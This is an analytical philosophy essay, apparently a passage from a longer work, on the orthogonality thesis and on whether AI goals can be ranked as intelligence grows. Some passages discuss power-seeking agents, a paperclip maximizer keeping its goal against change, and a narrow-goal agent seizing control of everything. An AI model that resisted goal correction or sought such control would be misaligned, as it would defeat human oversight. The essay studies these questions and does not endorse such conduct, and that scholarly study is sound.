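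In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a claim of this kind, though he thinks Bostrom's wording is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as being much less efficient, and goals that are too complicated to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. He doesn't claim that an agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely over time, which he thinks would be hard even to define.

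Armstrong's argument begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that pursues whatever reward signal we give it better than almost any other agent could. AIXI is impossible to build, but we can imagine asking it to design an agent that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. Armstrong thinks it would succeed. He argues that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some goal, no efficient real-world agent can exist. They must then also hold that a human society would fail to build such an agent even with a million years, huge resources and a strong reason to try, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one.

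Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *orthogonality thesis* distinguishes two versions of the claim. In the weak form, for any goal an agent could work towards, there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, such an agent also needs no special complication or defect. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no particular difficulty working out how to make a great many, and he infers that an agent that simply wants paperclips could do the same reasoning.

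The strong form compares the difficulty of building each agent with the difficulty of pursuing its goal. We can make this comparison for one goal at a time, so it doesn't require a ranking of goals either.

Yudkowsky argues for the thesis partly from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of a million possible descriptions, and a claim that none of those minds has some property has that many chances to be false. The sceptic in the Arbital discussion *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* replies that there are infinitely many whole numbers, yet none has two different prime factorizations. A theorem could likewise rule out some combinations of goal and intelligence, however many minds are possible. This is a good reply to the argument from numbers, but not to Armstrong's argument, which gives a reason to expect that agents with these combinations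 exist.

If "nearly any goal" means a large share of all goals, we need a way to measure shares. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines whether agents with "most possible final goals" would tend to seek power, and "most" requires such a measure too. If we count rankings, most goals contain a tie, because seven of the thirteen rankings of three cities do. If we measure length on the circle, almost no goals contain a tie, because only six points have one and single points have no length. Whether most goals contain a tie therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure puts the goals in order.

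### Replacing goals with alignment

Another commenter on *Proposal* agreed that goals are not a quantity but noted that people often discuss alignment instead, meaning how well an agent's goals match someone else's. Agents can be more or less aligned, and the commenter suggested measuring this with Kendall's tau.

Now that the second axis has an order, we can ask whether more intelligent agents are more aligned. This is a question about correlation, so knowing which agents are possible doesn't answer it.

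Suppose there are three levels of intelligence and three of alignment, and all nine combinations are possible. If there is one agent of each kind, intelligence and alignment have no correlation. If engineers build only three agents, one low on both scales, one in the middle on both and one high on both, the correlation is perfectly positive. If they instead pair high intelligence with low alignment, middle with middle, and low intelligence with high alignment, it is perfectly negative. Bostrom's thesis is equally true in all three cases, because all nine combinations remain possible. The correlation depends on how common each kind of agent is, or how likely people are to build it.

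Some people nevertheless treat the thesis as a claim about correlation. A third commenter called it "a great example of near zero correlation" between goals and intelligence. Bostrom's argument doesn't support this reading. Even a zero correlation would not show that the two are unrelated. If alignment is low for the least intelligent agents, high for those in the middle and low again for the most intelligent, the correlation can be zero even though we could predict an agent's alignment exactly from its intelligence.

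The answer also depends on whose goals we use as the standard. Mira and Tom rank the three cities in exactly opposite orders, so any strict ranking that scores 1/3 for agreement with Mira scores −1/3 for agreement with Tom. If more intelligent agents tend to agree more with Mira, they must tend to agree less with Tom. An engineer could report either trend as the relation between intelligence and alignment.

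### Goals too complex for the agent

Cannon accepts that goals can vary more than our experience of humans suggests, but he thinks Bostrom's exceptions defeat the thesis as stated. Limits on memory and processing power prevent an agent from having innumerable goals that it could not comprehend, and logic and physics prevent innumerable others from lasting because they would undermine themselves.

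Cannon is right about memory if we take the thesis literally and allow goals of any length. An agent with room for only n binary digits can store only finitely many goals, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ binary strings of n digits or fewer. There are infinitely many possible goals, so no finite agent can have nearly any goal. Armstrong's version avoids this problem because it covers only goals of feasible complexity, but Cannon's objection still holds in that feasibility depends on the agent.

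This objection ranks goals by how much capacity they require, although its part about self-undermining goals needs only a list of excluded combinations. The ranking can correlate with intelligence even if highly intelligent agents can have any of the goals under discussion. Suppose intelligence and goal complexity each run from 1 to 3, and an agent can have any goal whose complexity is no higher than its intelligence. With one agent for each allowed combination, the average goal complexity is 1 at the first level of intelligence, 1.5 at the second and 2 at the third. The average rises with intelligence, but an agent at the third level can still have the simplest goal.

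*a semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis*, another LessWrong post, goes further and argues that very intelligent agents cannot have very simple goals. Semiotics is the study of signs, and the post treats a goal as a sign inside the agent whose meaning depends on its relations to other signs. As the agent learns more, those relations change, which changes the goal.

The post gives the example of a program that learns to find yellow cheese in a computer maze. A simple program represents its goal as a colour and shape on the screen. A superintelligent program with the same goal would know that the maze was part of a game, that people ran the game and that it could build another copy. Its representation of the goal would be much more complex, so the post concludes that intelligence and final goals are correlated in complexity.

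One commenter objected to the post's premise that an agent must distinguish the state of the world it is aiming for from all others. A utility function can give many states the same number, and there need not be one best state. An agent that wants more paperclips needs to tell a world with more of them from a world with fewer, but it can treat two worlds with the same number of paperclips as equally good. Its picture of the world may become far more detailed while its rule for comparing worlds stays the same.

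Another commenter suggested describing both agents' goals from the same outside point of view. On that description, the more intelligent program has a richer idea of cheese but not a different goal. This seems right if goals are rankings of outcomes. The more intelligent program can distinguish more outcomes, so its ranking is longer. But if both programs rank the outcomes they can both represent in the same order, it would be misleading to say that they have different goals. The critique shows that intelligence can make the description of a goal more complex, but the goal could still be to maximize paperclips.

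When asked, the post's author could not say which way goals would change as intelligence increased. The author expected only that agents with similar intelligence and surroundings would tend to have similar goals. This weaker claim requires measuring how similar goals are, but not ranking them.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor argued in 2024 that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values the same, a view she calls the obliqueness thesis. Her reason is that agents do not divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. She therefore rejects both the strong form of orthogonality, the view that intelligence and goals are independent, and what she calls the diagonality thesis, the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

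One of her arguments relies on the fact that different combinations of beliefs and utilities can lead to the same choices. Suppose Mira is choosing between a picnic and a museum, and thinks sun and rain are equally likely. A second person who thinks the probability of sun is 2/3, but cares half as much as Mira about what happens in the sun, would make the same choice.

| | Chance of sun | Picnic in sun, rain | Museum in sun, rain | Expected utility of picnic | Expected utility of museum |
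|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 1/2 | 4, 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Second person | 2/3 | 2, 0 | 0.5, 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

The second person's expected utility for any plan is two-thirds of Mira's, so the two will always choose the same plan, and we can't tell from their choices which of them is more confident of sun and which cares more about it. Taylor infers that if intelligence affects beliefs, it probably affects values as well. The example doesn't establish this, since an agent might store its probabilities and utilities separately even if nobody could recover them from its choices. It does show that an observer who wants to plot an agent's goal must first make an assumption about its beliefs.

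Taylor's argument about concepts is stronger. An agent describes its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and may later learn that nothing quite like that exists. Someone who wants to honour river spirits, for example, has to decide what to do after concluding that there are none. The old ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how to rank outcomes described in the new terms. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating a goal in such cases, though she says she would change her mind about this argument if someone found one.

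She also argues that as agents become more intelligent, their preferences become more like those of an expected-utility maximizer, partly because of money pumps. How much weight this deserves depends on whether the disputed premises of money-pump arguments are true.

None of this requires a ranking of goals. To say that goals change, we only need to tell one goal from another. To say that they do not converge, we need some idea of how close together they are. Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, though she admits that it is unclear what question she is answering. A commenter guessed 60 degrees. Such an angle would require goals to have a direction to compare with the direction of increasing intelligence.

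### Selection for intelligence

The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, following the philosopher Nick Land, does expect goals to drift in one direction, towards the pursuit of intelligence itself. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, lumpenspace's essay from April 2026, argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open should have a survival advantage over those with narrow goals. The essay accepts that intelligence doesn't guarantee human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible.

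The main argument is that keeping a narrow goal takes extra work. As a paperclip maximizer learns more physics, it has to keep translating "paperclip" into its new concepts. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue power directly. Lumpenspace sees humans as weak evidence for the claim, because the evolved urge to explore the next valley has grown into a desire to map the universe.

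Two other works appeal to selection. *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* argues that an agent's beliefs and its own representation of its goals evolve together, so orthogonality holds only for goals that someone outside the agent defines. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that evolved intelligence always involves values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Neither claim gives a ranking of goals, and both apply more to evolved agents than to all the agents that someone could design.

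The essay's critics replied that the orthogonality thesis was never about which goals win a competition. One thought it obvious that competition favours some goals, and said the thesis is about what someone who understood intelligence could build from scratch. Yudkowsky does present his thesis as a claim about possible designs. But lumpenspace had already conceded that such designs are possible, and was arguing against people who also expect narrow goals to survive in practice.

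Other critics doubted that competition favours intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so selection may remove any intelligence that an agent doesn't need. Ants are very successful without much intelligence, and simple machines that copied themselves quickly might spread further than clever ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. A supporter added that intelligence helps agents obtain energy, and that the most intelligent species on Earth controls the most energy. Whether intelligence helps an agent obtain more energy than it uses probably depends on the environment.

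Lumpenspace thinks the strongest objection is that an agent with a narrow goal might gain control of everything before selection could change it. Lumpenspace replies that such an agent would still need great intelligence to keep control. But the agent might need intelligence only as a means. Yudkowsky makes this point about paperclip maximizers, which can do science because science leads to more paperclips.

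He also explains why such an agent would try to keep its goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he expects more people would die if he took it. In the same way, a paperclip maximizer can rank the goals it might adopt by how many paperclips each would produce, and will usually find its present goal at or near the top. This ranking depends on the agent's preferences, so a staple maximizer would rank the goals differently. Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store.

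Lumpenspace orders goals by how far they favour intelligence, and predicts that selection will push agents up that order. One commenter questioned whether there is a single order, since an agent can become more intelligent in different ways, for example by learning different kinds of mathematics. Success in competition might not give a ranking either, because the results could form a cycle, as Mira's comparisons of flats did.

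Taylor commented that, since intelligent agents tend to have different goals from unintelligent ones, it is "not a type error to say some goals are smarter than others". A type error is a mistake about what kind of thing one is describing. One way to interpret her remark is to rank goals by the average intelligence of the agents that have them. This gives a valid ranking, with ties, of the goals that agents actually have, but it depends on which agents exist. If a company built a million superintelligent paperclip maximizers, making paperclips would rank very high, even though it would be no better a goal than before.

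### Which claims need an order

All the claims in this debate require some way to tell one goal from another, and most require more structure than that.

| Claim | What else it requires |
|---|---|
| For each feasible goal, a highly intelligent agent could have it | nothing |
| Most goals would lead an agent to seek power | a way to measure shares of the set of goals |
| An agent's intelligence tells us nothing about its goal | probabilities for different kinds of agent |
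| More intelligent agents have more similar goals | probabilities, and a measure of how close goals are |
| Agents move towards goals that favour intelligence | an order of goals by how far they favour it, and facts about how agents change |
| More intelligent agents have better goals | probabilities, and an order of goals by merit |

The first four claims could be true even if goals have no order. Goals could depend on intelligence without becoming better or worse as intelligence increases. For example, we might find that the most intelligent agents nearly all have one of three goals and that less intelligent agents have many others. This would refute the claim that we can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence, but the goals would still have no order.

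Drift is harder to classify. Mira's preferences could move steadily clockwise around the circle of goals over three cities as she became more intelligent. We could describe this movement without ranking any goals, but after a full turn her preferences would be back where they started. We would need an order like lumpenspace's to say that they had moved further towards something.

The last claim, that goals improve with intelligence, requires a ranking by merit, but such a ranking could exist without the claim being true. If Parfit is right that some final goals are worse than others, we could plot merit against intelligence, and there might be very intelligent agents at every level of merit. Bostrom points out that his thesis could hold even if there were objective moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them, because an agent could be excellent at planning and still be unable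 to understand those facts. Yudkowsky similarly separates the question of which values are more justified from what a paperclip maximizer will do, since such an agent never considers justification. If goals have no ranking until someone chooses a standard, the claim that they improve with intelligence is incomplete without one, and it may be true by Mira's standard but false by Tom's.
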